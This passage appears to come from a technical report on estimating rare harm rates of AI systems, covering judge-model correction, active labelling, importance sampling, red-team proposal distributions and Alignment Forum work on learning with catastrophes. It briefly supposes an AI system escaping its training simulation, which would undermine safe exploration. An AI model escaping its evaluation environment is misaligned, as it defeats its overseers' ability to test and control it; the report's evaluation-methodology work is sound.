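Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models) as trusted labels and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They computed 90% intervals for each of 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the interval from the judge's labels alone never contained the true win rate.

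| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Correction by sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.76 to 0.96 |

All three methods reached roughly 90% coverage or more. But a normal interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using the judges didn't reduce the number of human votes needed. The judges were not much better than chance at predicting the votes, with a sensitivity minus false-positive rate between 0.14 and 0.46, where a perfect judge would score 1.

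In robotics, a simulator can take the place of the judge. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm's policy for picking up objects. They had trained it only on a tomato and wanted its average score over about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each object's real score was the average of five attempts, its simulated score was the average of 100, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By their measure of trials saved, matching the narrower interval without the simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on average.

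The reduction in real trials depended on the correlation between simulated and real results. For a second policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59, and using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

Under the formula ρ², a correlation of 0.72 should save about half the trials. Badithela and colleagues saved fewer, partly because they kept λ = 1 and used betting intervals, which guarantee coverage in small samples. They also tried a control-variate method without that guarantee, and its coverage sometimes got worse as they added simulations. The coverage guarantee requires real and simulated objects to come from the same distribution, but the extra simulated objects in the robot experiment came from a different collection from the real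 ones.

### When the labelled runs differ from the rest

Prediction-powered inference can be badly biased if the labelled runs have a different failure rate from the runs under evaluation. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and half of the labelled answers are failures, its misses and false positives cancel and the average of Y − f is zero. If only 10% of the assistant's answers are failures, the judge flags 18% of them, and prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 also gives an estimate of 18%. The older formula gives (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), which is the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason.

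The older formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail when an evaluator measures the rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a sensitivity minus false-positive rate of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing error rates in this subject produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the worse one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any correction between them. An evaluator who does this anyway can draw the labels at random from each model's runs and use prediction-powered inference instead.

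### Labelling suspicious runs more often

Random labelling wastes most of the experts' time on answers that are obviously harmless. The evaluator can instead give each run i its own probability πᵢ of going to an expert, and divide the expert's score by πᵢ. A harmful run with a 1% chance of being labelled counts as 100 harmful runs if an expert labels it, and as zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the estimate is unbiased for any set of known probabilities above zero.

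Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this with a judge's predictions. The estimate is the average over all N runs of

fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ,

where ξᵢ is 1 if an expert labels run i and 0 if not. The same form appears in doubly robust estimation, which evaluates a policy from another policy's recorded runs. The labelling adds a variance of

E[(Y − f)²(1/π − 1)]/N.

For a fixed expected number of labels, this is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(Y − f)²], given what the evaluator can see of the run. If f is zero and Y is 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error is the probability of harm. A run that is 10,000 times as likely to be harmful should therefore be 100 times as likely to get a label.

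In the example with a million answers, 8% of the 1,090 flagged answers are harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of the others. The square-root rule makes a flagged answer about 90 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one. With 10,000 expert labels, a nearly optimal plan is to label every flagged answer and use the other 8,910 labels on randomly chosen unflagged ones.

| Use of 10,000 expert labels at a harm rate of one in 10,000 | Relative standard error |
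|---|---|
| Random answers, no judge | 100% |
| Correction by sensitivity and false-positive rate | about 350% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 320% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 96% |
| All flagged answers and a random sample of the rest | 35% |

The last plan is about as precise as 83,000 random labels. Almost all of its remaining error comes from the ten harmful answers that the judge missed. Each has a 1 in 112 chance of being labeled. About 91% of the time, the experts find none of them, and the estimate is 90 harmful answers per million. If they find one, it counts as 112, and the estimate rises to about 202. With a judge that caught only half the harmful answers, the relative standard error would be 75%.

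The jumps get worse as the probability of labelling an unflagged answer approaches zero. If each unflagged answer had a one in 100,000 chance of a label, the evaluator would report 90 per million in 9,999 evaluations out of 10,000, and about 100,000 per million in the other. The average over all evaluations would still be correct, but the only results close to the truth would be those that missed the unflagged harm entirely. If the probability were exactly zero, the estimate would always leave out that harm. This is why labelling only the most suspicious runs is a good way to find failures but doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

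Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the rule with uniform sampling. If the budget covers 1% of runs and half of it goes to uniform sampling, every run has at least a 0.5% chance of being labelled, so no labelled run gets a weight above 200. In their experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, active labelling needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that active labelling can give noisier estimates than uniform labelling when the uncertainty scores are poor.

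Pinterest samples content in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. They advise favouring suspicious items only as strongly as needed to find enough violations.

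### Deciding when to check for a catastrophe

The Alignment Forum post on adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes applies known checking probabilities to a policy that is still learning. At each of T steps, an adversary sets a reward R between 0 and 1 and a catastrophic risk C for each of K options, and the learner picks an option. Its payoff is R − C/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance. With probability b, the step is used for exploration, and the learner sees R and C but earns nothing. Otherwise, it earns the payoff without seeing it.

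Because C/τ can be enormous, the learner works with the capped payoff R − min(C/τ, z). It divides this by b after an exploration step and records zero after any other step, so the recorded value is correct on average. The ideal exploration probability is

min(C/(zτ), 1).

With τ = 0.000001 and z = 10, the learner should check an option 10% of the time if its risk is one in a million. If the risk is one in 100,000 or more, the learner should check the option every time, and so never use it.

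The learner doesn't have these ideal probabilities. The post assumes that the learner has estimates that are never too low and add up to at most H times the ideal total, and that one option is always safe. The learner explores with a probability equal to its estimate or a floor γ, whichever is larger. Like mixing in uniform sampling, the floor limits how large a recorded value can get, here to z/γ. An existing algorithm, Exp3, then uses the recorded values to choose among the options.

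The learner's regret is the amount by which its total payoff falls short of the best single option's. The post's theorem uses the quantities

η = (2(z + 1)/γ)√((e − 1)TK ln K) and B = (H/z)(2α + η + T),

where α and ζ are any positive numbers. According to the proof, the learner takes fewer than ζ + B exploration steps and has a regret below 2α + η + B, except with probability at most

2exp(−γ²α²/(2z²T)) + exp(−ζ²/(8T)).

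Setting z to T^(1/6) and γ to T^(−1/6) makes both bounds grow as T^(5/6), so exploration takes up a smaller share of the steps as T grows. Neither bound depends on τ, no matter how severe the catastrophe is. The proof omits the exploration steps required by the floor alone. There can be γT of these, which also grows as T^(5/6).

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice, and the post calls the result a proof of concept. With two options, H = 1 and 95% confidence, the regret bound after a million steps is about 1.2 million, including the floor's steps, while a learner that explored at every step and earned nothing would have a regret of at most a million. After a trillion steps, the bound is about 11% of the number of steps.

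In the post, the learner also gets more information than a test run usually provides. An exploration step reveals the risk C itself, whereas a single run with a one-in-a-million risk almost always shows no harm. If C could only be 0 or 1, the ideal rule would check exactly the steps that would end in catastrophe, and the learner's estimates would have to identify all of them in advance.

### Active testing

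Active testing applies selective labelling to a fixed pool of test questions. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the policy is likely to fail, and the evaluator labels more of those questions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test, can learn from a few examples in its prompt, and doesn't need updating as labels come in. The paper also introduces a way to estimate active testing's error from a single evaluation, so an evaluator can tell whether the method is working.

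A more recent method builds on Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling. The evaluator divides the questions into groups and labels a number from each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a model answers 95% of the easy questions correctly, which make up 80% of the pool, and half of the hard ones. Under this rule, 64 of 100 labels go to easy questions and 36 to hard ones. The standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.035 for 100 questions drawn at random, so the 100 labels give about the same precision as 160 randomly drawn ones.

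The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations before labelling, so any practical method has to approximate them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) does so without training a model, and its estimates remain unbiased. On several language and image benchmarks, with Qwen and GPT models, it beat uniform sampling and came close to an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations.

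For robots, each label requires a physical trial. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses budgets of 100 real trials and chooses which camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions to test. It compares six combinations of a surrogate model and a rule for picking the next trial. It estimates performance over a fixed set of configurations, so its results may not hold outside that set.

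## Importance sampling: drawing from where harm is likely and reweighting

Choosing which runs to label saves experts' time, but it can't help an evaluator whose runs contain no harm. With importance sampling, the evaluator draws runs from a distribution under which harm is common, then weights each result to correct for the change in distribution. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) dates the method's first use to 1950, in estimates of how often nuclear particles get through a shield.

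### The identity and the ideal proposal

Let x be a complete run, here a request together with the assistant's answer, and let h(x) be 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if not. The target distribution p gives the probability of each run in ordinary use. The proposal distribution q is the one the evaluator actually samples from. The harm rate c is the average of h under p:

E_p[h] = Σ p(x)h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

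E_p[h] = Σ q(x) × h(x)p(x)/q(x)

This is now an average over runs drawn from q:

E_p[h] = E_q[h p/q]

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If a harmful run is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as in ordinary use, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful run. For continuous outcomes, such as a robot's starting pose, the sums become integrals and p and q become densities.

The second line divides by q(x), so q(x) must be positive wherever p(x)h(x) is positive, which is called the support condition. The proposal can leave out harmless runs because they add nothing to the sum. If it leaves out some harmful runs, the estimate converges to c minus the probability of those runs under p.

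The estimate is the average of the weighted scores, h(x)p(x)/q(x), over n runs from q. It is unbiased, and its variance is

(E_q[(h p/q)²] − c²)/n.

The ideal proposal is p(x)h(x)/c, the target distribution restricted to harmful runs. With it, every weighted score would equal c, so the variance would be zero and a single run would give the exact answer. The evaluator can't construct it directly because its formula contains c, the number they want to estimate. Making ordinary runs and keeping only the harmful ones does produce samples from it, but each sample takes about 1/c runs and its weight is still unknown.

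The ideal proposal, which is the target in practice, draws x with probability proportional to p(x)h(x). Elvira and Martino point out that a mismatch with this ideal worsens the estimate most where q is small, which is why practitioners usually prefer a proposal that is too wide to one that is too narrow. For expected harm, the severity H(x) replaces h(x), so the ideal proposal favours severe outcomes as well as likely ones.

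### An example with two types of harm

Suppose the assistant causes two types of harm. Type A, dangerous advice about drug doses, occurs in 9 of every 100,000 ordinary runs, and type B in 1 of every 100,000, so the harm rate is 0.0001. The evaluator doesn't know these figures but suspects that questions about doses lead to harm, and builds a proposal under which half of all runs show type A harm and one in 1,000 shows type B. Within each type, the proposal keeps harmful runs in the same proportions as in ordinary use, so they all have the same weight.

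| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in ordinary use | 0.00009 | 0.00001 |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Importance weight | 0.00018 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to E_q[(h p/q)²] | 1.62 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |

The contributions add up to 11.62 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting c² = 10⁻⁸ and dividing by c² gives a relative variance of 10.6/n. After 500 runs, the relative standard error is about 15%, compared with about 450% for direct sampling.

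Type B makes up a tenth of the harm but causes most of the error in the estimate. There is a 61% chance that 500 runs contain no type B harm, in which case the estimate is about 0.00009. One run with type B harm adds 0.00002 to the estimate. Both estimates are close to the true value only because type B is a small part of the total harm.

If the two types swapped frequencies, the evaluator would have suspected the wrong one, and the relative standard error would be 127%. In 61% of evaluations, the estimate would be about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate, but the scores would vary so little that the estimate would look accurate to within 5%.

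### Red teams and mixtures

Knowledge of where harm is likely often comes from a red team, a group of people or programs that tries to make the policy fail. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an automated version for use in training. An adversary plays the part of the environment and earns a reward whenever a judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic. Christiano sees serious problems with this approach and doesn't think it can work on its own.

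A list of failures is enough for training, but an estimate requires a distribution that gives every input a known probability, including harmful inputs that nobody has found yet. A red team can build one by turning each failure into a template. If a question about one drug drew a harmful answer, the team would write a template for that question and draw the drug, the patient's age and the wording at random with known probabilities. The evaluator can also start from the target distribution and raise the probability of inputs that look risky.

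Several red teams can each supply a proposal. Suppose one team's proposal gives type A harm a probability of 0.5 and type B one in a million, another's does the reverse, and the evaluator takes 250 runs from each. The second team's proposal will occasionally produce a type A run. Dividing the policy's probability of type A harm, 0.00009, by that proposal's probability gives the run a weight of 90, which dominates the estimate. Dividing by the average of the two proposals' probabilities gives 0.00036. The relative standard error is about 6% if every run is weighted by the average, and about 2,900% if each is weighted by its own proposal. Elvira and Martino report that using the average never gives a larger variance. It requires calculating each run's probability under all the proposals, but this adds little work when most of the work is running the policy.

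*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends including the target distribution as one of the components because this bounds the weights. If a share ε of the runs comes from the target, q(x) is at least εp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. The relative variance is then at most 1/(εcn), which is about 1/ε times the relative variance of direct sampling. In the original example, drawing a tenth of the runs from the target raises the relative standard error only from 14.6% to 15.4%.

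Drawing some runs from the target makes the estimate unbiased even when the proposal is bad, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. Suppose the proposal leaves out type B entirely and a tenth of the runs come from the target. Type B then has a probability of one in a million per run, so a set of 500 runs has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. If it does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.02, which is 200 times the true rate. The relative standard error is back to about 450%.

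### The cross-entropy method

An evaluator without a red team can sometimes use the runs to improve the proposal. The cross-entropy method does this when each run has a graded score for how close it came to harm, such as a car's smallest distance from a wall. Let S(x) be a score that is higher for more dangerous runs, with harm when S(x) reaches γ. The evaluator picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means, and then works as follows.

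1. Draw samples from the current proposal, starting with the target distribution, and score them.
2. Find the score that the top tenth of the samples exceed. Use it as a temporary threshold, or use γ if the score is already higher than that.
3. Weight the samples above the threshold by p(x)/q(x), and pick the member of the family that gives them the highest weighted total of log probabilities. This is the next proposal.
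4. Repeat until the threshold is γ. Then draw fresh samples from the last proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The third step finds the member q of the family that is closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The part of this divergence that depends on q is −E_p[h log q]/c. Since c only scales this expression, the evaluator can find the best q without knowing c.

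For example, let x be a standard normal variable, with harm when x exceeds 4, which has a probability of 0.000032. The family is all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With very large samples, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Threshold | Mean of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

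With a mean of 4.23, the relative variance is 4.5/n, so about 113 runs give a relative standard error of 20%. Direct sampling would take about 790,000. The three rounds of fitting also need runs, perhaps 1,000 each. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein note that the parameters found this way approach the lowest-variance ones as the event gets rarer. Here the lowest-variance mean is 4.12, already close to 4.23.

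The method can also produce a proposal that gives the estimate infinite variance. If the family allows any standard deviation, the best fit to the harmful outcomes has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. Far above 4, this proposal's density falls much faster than the target's, so the weights grow without limit. In this example, the variance is infinite for any standard deviation below 0.71. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

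Recent versions try to prevent it. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the method refines a mixture of distributions through a series of increasingly rare events. The mixture can cover several separate failure regions. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, first look for all the failure regions, then fit the proposal under a constraint that keeps the variance finite. They add that finite variance still doesn't guarantee stable results with a fixed number of samples.

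When each score comes from a slow physical simulation, a faster approximate model can do most of the scoring. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) uses the evolving proposal to find where correcting that model is most necessary, and gets accurate estimates with far fewer full simulations.

### Learning from weaker agents

The cross-entropy method did not suit the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018, because each run showed only whether the agent had failed. If no run in the first round fails, all the scores are zero and the method has no top tenth to learn from. The researchers instead used earlier versions of the same agents, which had failed much more often during training.

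One agent drove a simulated car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other was the simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A neural network learned from the training records to predict f(x), the probability of failure for each starting condition x (the track or the pose). The network also took the stage of training as an input, so that it could distinguish weak versions of the agent from strong ones.

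To estimate the failure rate, the researchers drew starting conditions from the target distribution p(x), accepted each with probability √f(x), and ran the agent only on the accepted ones. The proposal is therefore proportional to p(x)√f(x), and the weight is Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f(x) over the target. Estimating Z takes many draws but no runs of the agent. Because p(x) cancels in the weight, the evaluator needs to sample from the target but not to calculate its probabilities.

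The square root appears because the result now depends on chance as well as on x. If F(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the sum Σ p(x)²F(x)/q(x) determines the variance, and it is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√F(x). The same rule gave the best labelling probabilities.

Some variance remains even with the best proposal of this kind. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 is risky, and a risky request draws a harmful answer a tenth of the time. The best way to choose requests is to use only the risky ones. The relative variance over n runs is then 9/n, so a relative standard error of 20% takes 225 runs.

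| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at a time and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. For the humanoid, this found failures about 3,100 times as fast as random testing, but estimating the failure rate was only 34 times as fast, because a good estimate has to cover all of the agent's weak spots and not just one. The researchers also used the predictor to help choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid, and the version they chose was over three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

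The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar places, but they don't have to fail equally often. If f(x) is too high by the same factor everywhere, Z rises by the same factor as √f(x) and the weights don't change. But if the strong agent fails from poses that the weak ones handled well, the predictor gives those poses a low probability of failure. Most estimates then come out too low, as they do for the evaluator who suspected the wrong type of harm. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike.

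One of their comparisons shows that the starting conditions that make an agent fail can change. They restarted agents from the conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent no longer failed from any of those conditions, although it still failed from others.

They suggest running direct sampling alongside the predictor and using the direct-sampling estimate if direct sampling finds at least several failures. The evaluation then never takes more than twice as many runs as direct sampling alone, but this doesn't help when harm is too rare for direct sampling to find. The researchers also couldn't have checked their results for much safer agents, since measuring the true failure rates already took 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones.

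### Choosing a policy when catastrophes are too rare to meet

On 29 October 2016, Ryan Carey posted *Online Learning 2*, which works out what an evaluator can guarantee if it assumes in advance that a proposal is good enough. The risk tolerance τ comes from this post, and Carey credits the idea to Jessica Taylor.

A learner has K policies to choose from. On input x, policy i earns a reward R(x, i) of at most b and carries a catastrophic risk C(x, i), and its payoff is R − C/τ. At least one policy never risks a catastrophe. During an exploration phase, catastrophes do no damage because they happen in simulation or because people evaluate the proposed actions without carrying them out. The learner then picks one policy for deployment, where inputs come from a known distribution p. The chosen policy's expected payoff should be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

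Ordinary inputs almost never reveal the risk, so the learner also gets a guess at each policy's distribution of catastrophic inputs. This guess represents the red team. The true distribution is the ideal proposal, with C in place of h. Carey assumes that the guess contains a grain of truth, meaning that, for some known number a, it gives every input at least 1/a of the probability that the ideal proposal gives it.

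This assumption limits the error however rare the harm is. It requires

q(x) ≥ p(x)h(x)/(ac),

and rearranging gives

h(x)p(x)/q(x) ≤ ac.

So no weighted score can exceed a times the true harm rate, c. Since the scores are never negative and average c, their mean square is at most ac × c = ac². Subtracting c² and dividing by nc² gives a relative variance of at most (a − 1)/n.

With a = 20, reaching a relative standard error of 20% takes at most 19/0.04 = 475 runs. This bound doesn't depend on the harm rate, so 475 runs are enough whether the rate is one in a million, where direct sampling takes 25 million runs, or one in a billion. Even a quite crude guess could have a = 20. For example, if a red team names 20 possible distributions of harmful inputs and one of them is exactly right, the average of the 20 satisfies the assumption.

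The bound can be well above the true figure. In the two-type example, the ideal proposal would give type A a probability of 0.9 and type B 0.1, but the actual proposal gives them 0.5 and 0.001. So a is 100 and the bound is 99/n, while the true figure is 10.6/n, because the factor of 100 applies only to type B, which accounts for a tenth of the harm.

The bound also assumes that one run gives h(x) exactly, as in Carey's model, where the learner observes the risk C(x, i) directly. If x is only the request, and a risky request gets a harmful answer with probability s, the relative variance can be as high as (a/s − 1)/n. With a = 20 and s = 0.1, the evaluator needs up to about 5,000 runs instead of 475. Importance sampling the answers as well as the requests would avoid this, but it requires a proposal distribution for the policy's outputs.

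To choose between policies, the learner draws one input from p to observe the reward and another from the guess to observe the risk. It caps the weighted penalty at a(ε + b), which can't make a dangerous policy look acceptable. If a policy's true expected penalty is at least ε + b, its capped average is too, so its payoff is at most −ε, which is at least ε below the safe policy's. If the true expected penalty is lower, no weighted penalty reaches the cap and the payoff is unchanged.

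Carey then applies a standard algorithm called Median Elimination, which discards the worse half of the remaining policies in each round. Leaving out a constant factor, it needs

K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²

steps. With b = 1, a = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 580,000 steps per policy. Without the guess, 1/τ replaces a(ε + b), and at τ = 0.000001 the same formula gives about 10¹⁵. Both figures use only the range of the payoffs and so overstate the number of runs needed.

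### Where the factor a could come from

In the comments, Christiano compared the result to repeatedly testing a policy on inputs from the guessed distribution until it seems safe. Under the grain-of-truth assumption, if the policy can cause harm, each such run is harmful with probability at least 1/a. With a = 20, such a policy would have less than a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without causing harm. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to a, while Carey's bound grows with a². Christiano suggested that the post did not use the fact that the target risk is zero.

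Taylor replied that the dependence on a² was almost certainly unnecessary, and the variance bound above, which grows with a, supports this. Taylor thought the main difference was the goal, since the learner weighs reward against risk instead of requiring zero risk. If the tolerance τ is zero, the two procedures are the same.

In Christiano's version, 59 clean runs would be enough to reject any harm rate above zero, even one in a trillion. Almost all of that confidence comes from the assumption that *a* is at most 20, and Carey concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very hard to find. The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, replaces *a* with risk estimates, which would also be very difficult to obtain.

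The evaluator can't learn a from the weighted runs, because harm that the proposal misses doesn't show up in them. In the two-type example, before any type B run appears, the largest weighted score is 0.00018 and the estimate is 0.00009. Their ratio suggests that a is 2, when it is really 100. Mixing in the target distribution guarantees that a is at most 1/(εc), but this bound is 10 million if a tenth of the runs come from the target and the harm rate is one in a million.

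Harmful runs that someone found without using the proposal are more informative. Suppose users have reported 50 harmful answers that are representative of harm in ordinary use. These answers are then a sample from the ideal proposal, and the evaluator can calculate the weight p(x)/q(x) for each one. If no weight exceeds 20 times the estimated harm rate, the rule of three implies that at most about 6% of harm comes from runs with weights above that threshold.

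Before deployment, such reports can only describe an earlier policy, so the evaluator must still assume, as Uesato and colleagues did, that the new policy fails in the same situations as the old one. Carey's model has other practical difficulties. The learner must know the distribution of inputs in deployment, and exploration must be harmless, which would no longer be true if an AI system could escape from its training simulation.

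## How large the error can be, and how failure shows

The error of a weighted estimate depends on how far the proposal is from the ideal one. Write p* for the ideal proposal, p(x)h(x)/c. Each weighted score h(x)p(x)/q(x) then equals c times the ratio p*(x)/q(x). Substituting this into the variance formula, (E_q[(h p/q)²] − c²)/n, and dividing by c² gives

relative variance = (E_q[(p*/q)²] − 1)/n.

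The bracket is the chi-square divergence of p* from q, written χ²(p*‖q). It is the average, over runs drawn from q, of the squared difference between the ratio p*/q and 1. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. The formula is exact for any number of runs.

In the example with two types of harm, the divergence is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.001 − 1 = 10.6. For direct sampling, it is 1/c − 1.

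The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio over runs drawn from the ideal proposal:

KL(p*‖q) = Σ p*(x) ln(p*(x)/q(x)).

Taking logarithms makes the KL divergence much less sensitive to a few enormous ratios. exp(KL) is never larger than 1 + χ², and for direct sampling both equal 1/c.

### How many runs are needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that estimating the probability of a rare event takes about exp(KL(p*‖q)) samples, and that about this many are enough. Let L be the divergence, ĉ the estimate, and ℓ the log ratio ln(p*(x)/q(x)) for a run drawn from the ideal proposal. If n = exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0, the average relative error satisfies

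E|ĉ/c − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ℓ > L + t/2).

If n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(ĉ ≥ (1 − δ)c) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(ℓ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second inequality means that an estimate from too few runs is very probably too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the sample does not yet include the runs that carry most of the weight.

Both inequalities are useful only if ℓ stays close to its average, L. It often does when a run consists of many small steps, because ℓ is then a sum of many terms. The order of the two distributions also matters, because the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p*), is infinite if q can produce any harmless run.

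Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so direct sampling would take more than 10¹⁶ tries. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, exp(KL) is about 5 and χ² is about 5.1, so 130 tries give a relative standard error of 20%. The paper's figures for this example, 10⁴⁵ and 10²⁸ tries, are far too large.

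The theorem gives only a rough number of runs when ℓ varies a lot. If the two types of harm swap frequencies while the proposal stays the same, exp(KL) is 388, but ℓ has a standard deviation of 2.5, or a factor of 12 in either direction. The theorem requires about 240,000 runs to guarantee an average error of 20%, while the variance formula shows that 20,000 are enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap with a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimate to converge. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same threshold another way and also analyses estimates from fewer runs.

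The variance can be misleading in the other direction too. Let x be a standard normal variable, with harm when x exceeds 4, and let the proposal be a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Suppose harm also occurs in a region of negative x that the evaluator doesn't know about.

| Harmful outcomes | Share of harm in the unknown region | χ² | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 only | 0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
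| Above 4 or below −5 | 0.9% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.0 |
| Above 4 or below −3.6 | 83% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |

The proposal almost never produces a negative outcome. With 500 runs, the evaluator's estimate is typically within 10% of the true value in the second case, but only about a sixth of the true value in the third. The KL divergence distinguishes these two cases, but χ² is larger in the second, where the estimate is good. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) derives conditions under which a region is rare enough for an evaluator to miss safely.

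Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives minimum sample sizes that don't require ℓ to stay close to its average. With the ideal proposal as the target, the weighted sample must fail if n is below either

exp((KL − δ)/(1 + ε))/(1 + ε) or (1 + 2ε + χ² − δ)/(1 + ε)²,

where ε and δ are the errors the evaluator will accept. For the swapped example with ε = δ = 0.1, these come to about 190 and 670 runs.

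Failure here means either the estimate is too high by more than a fraction ε or a second average is off by more than δ. For the χ² condition, the second average is of (p*/q)², which determines the variance. If n ratios average at most 1 + ε, their squares average at most n(1 + ε)², a maximum reached when one run has all the weight. With 500 runs and ε = 0.1, that maximum is 605, which is below the true value of 810 in the swapped example. So a sample of 500 runs that doesn't overestimate the harm rate by more than 10% must underestimate the variance.

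### One rare event or every bounded score

Many guarantees for importance sampling compare q with the target distribution p instead of the ideal proposal, because they must hold for every bounded score at once. In one such result, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that exp(KL(p‖q)) samples are needed. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that about 1 + χ²(p‖q) samples are needed when the weights are self-normalised (divided by their sum).

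Such a guarantee can require far fewer runs than estimating a harm rate does. With direct sampling, q equals p and both divergences are zero, so a few hundred runs are enough to estimate any score between 0 and 1 to within a few hundredths. That error is acceptable for expected reward but far too large for estimating a harm rate of one in 10,000.

A single run from the ideal proposal for estimating harm gives the exact harm rate, but no number of runs from it can give the expected reward, because it never produces a harmless answer, which makes KL(p‖q) infinite. An evaluator who wants both numbers should therefore calculate the divergence for each separately or use separate samples.

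### A failure that looks like success

An evaluator can't usually calculate these divergences, because they depend on the harmful runs that the evaluation is meant to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theory may not be very useful in practice for this reason. Evaluators usually look for warning signs in the weights instead.

In the swapped example, a harmful run of type A has a weight of 0.00002 and one of type B has a weight of 0.09. An evaluation of 500 runs contains about 250 harmful runs of type A but usually none of type B. When it contains none of type B, the estimate is a tenth of the true rate, which is 0.0001.

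| | No type B run (61% of evaluations) | One type B run (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harm rate | 0.00001 | 0.00019 |
| Estimated relative standard error | 4.5% | 95% |
| Effective sample size, all runs | 250 | 250 |
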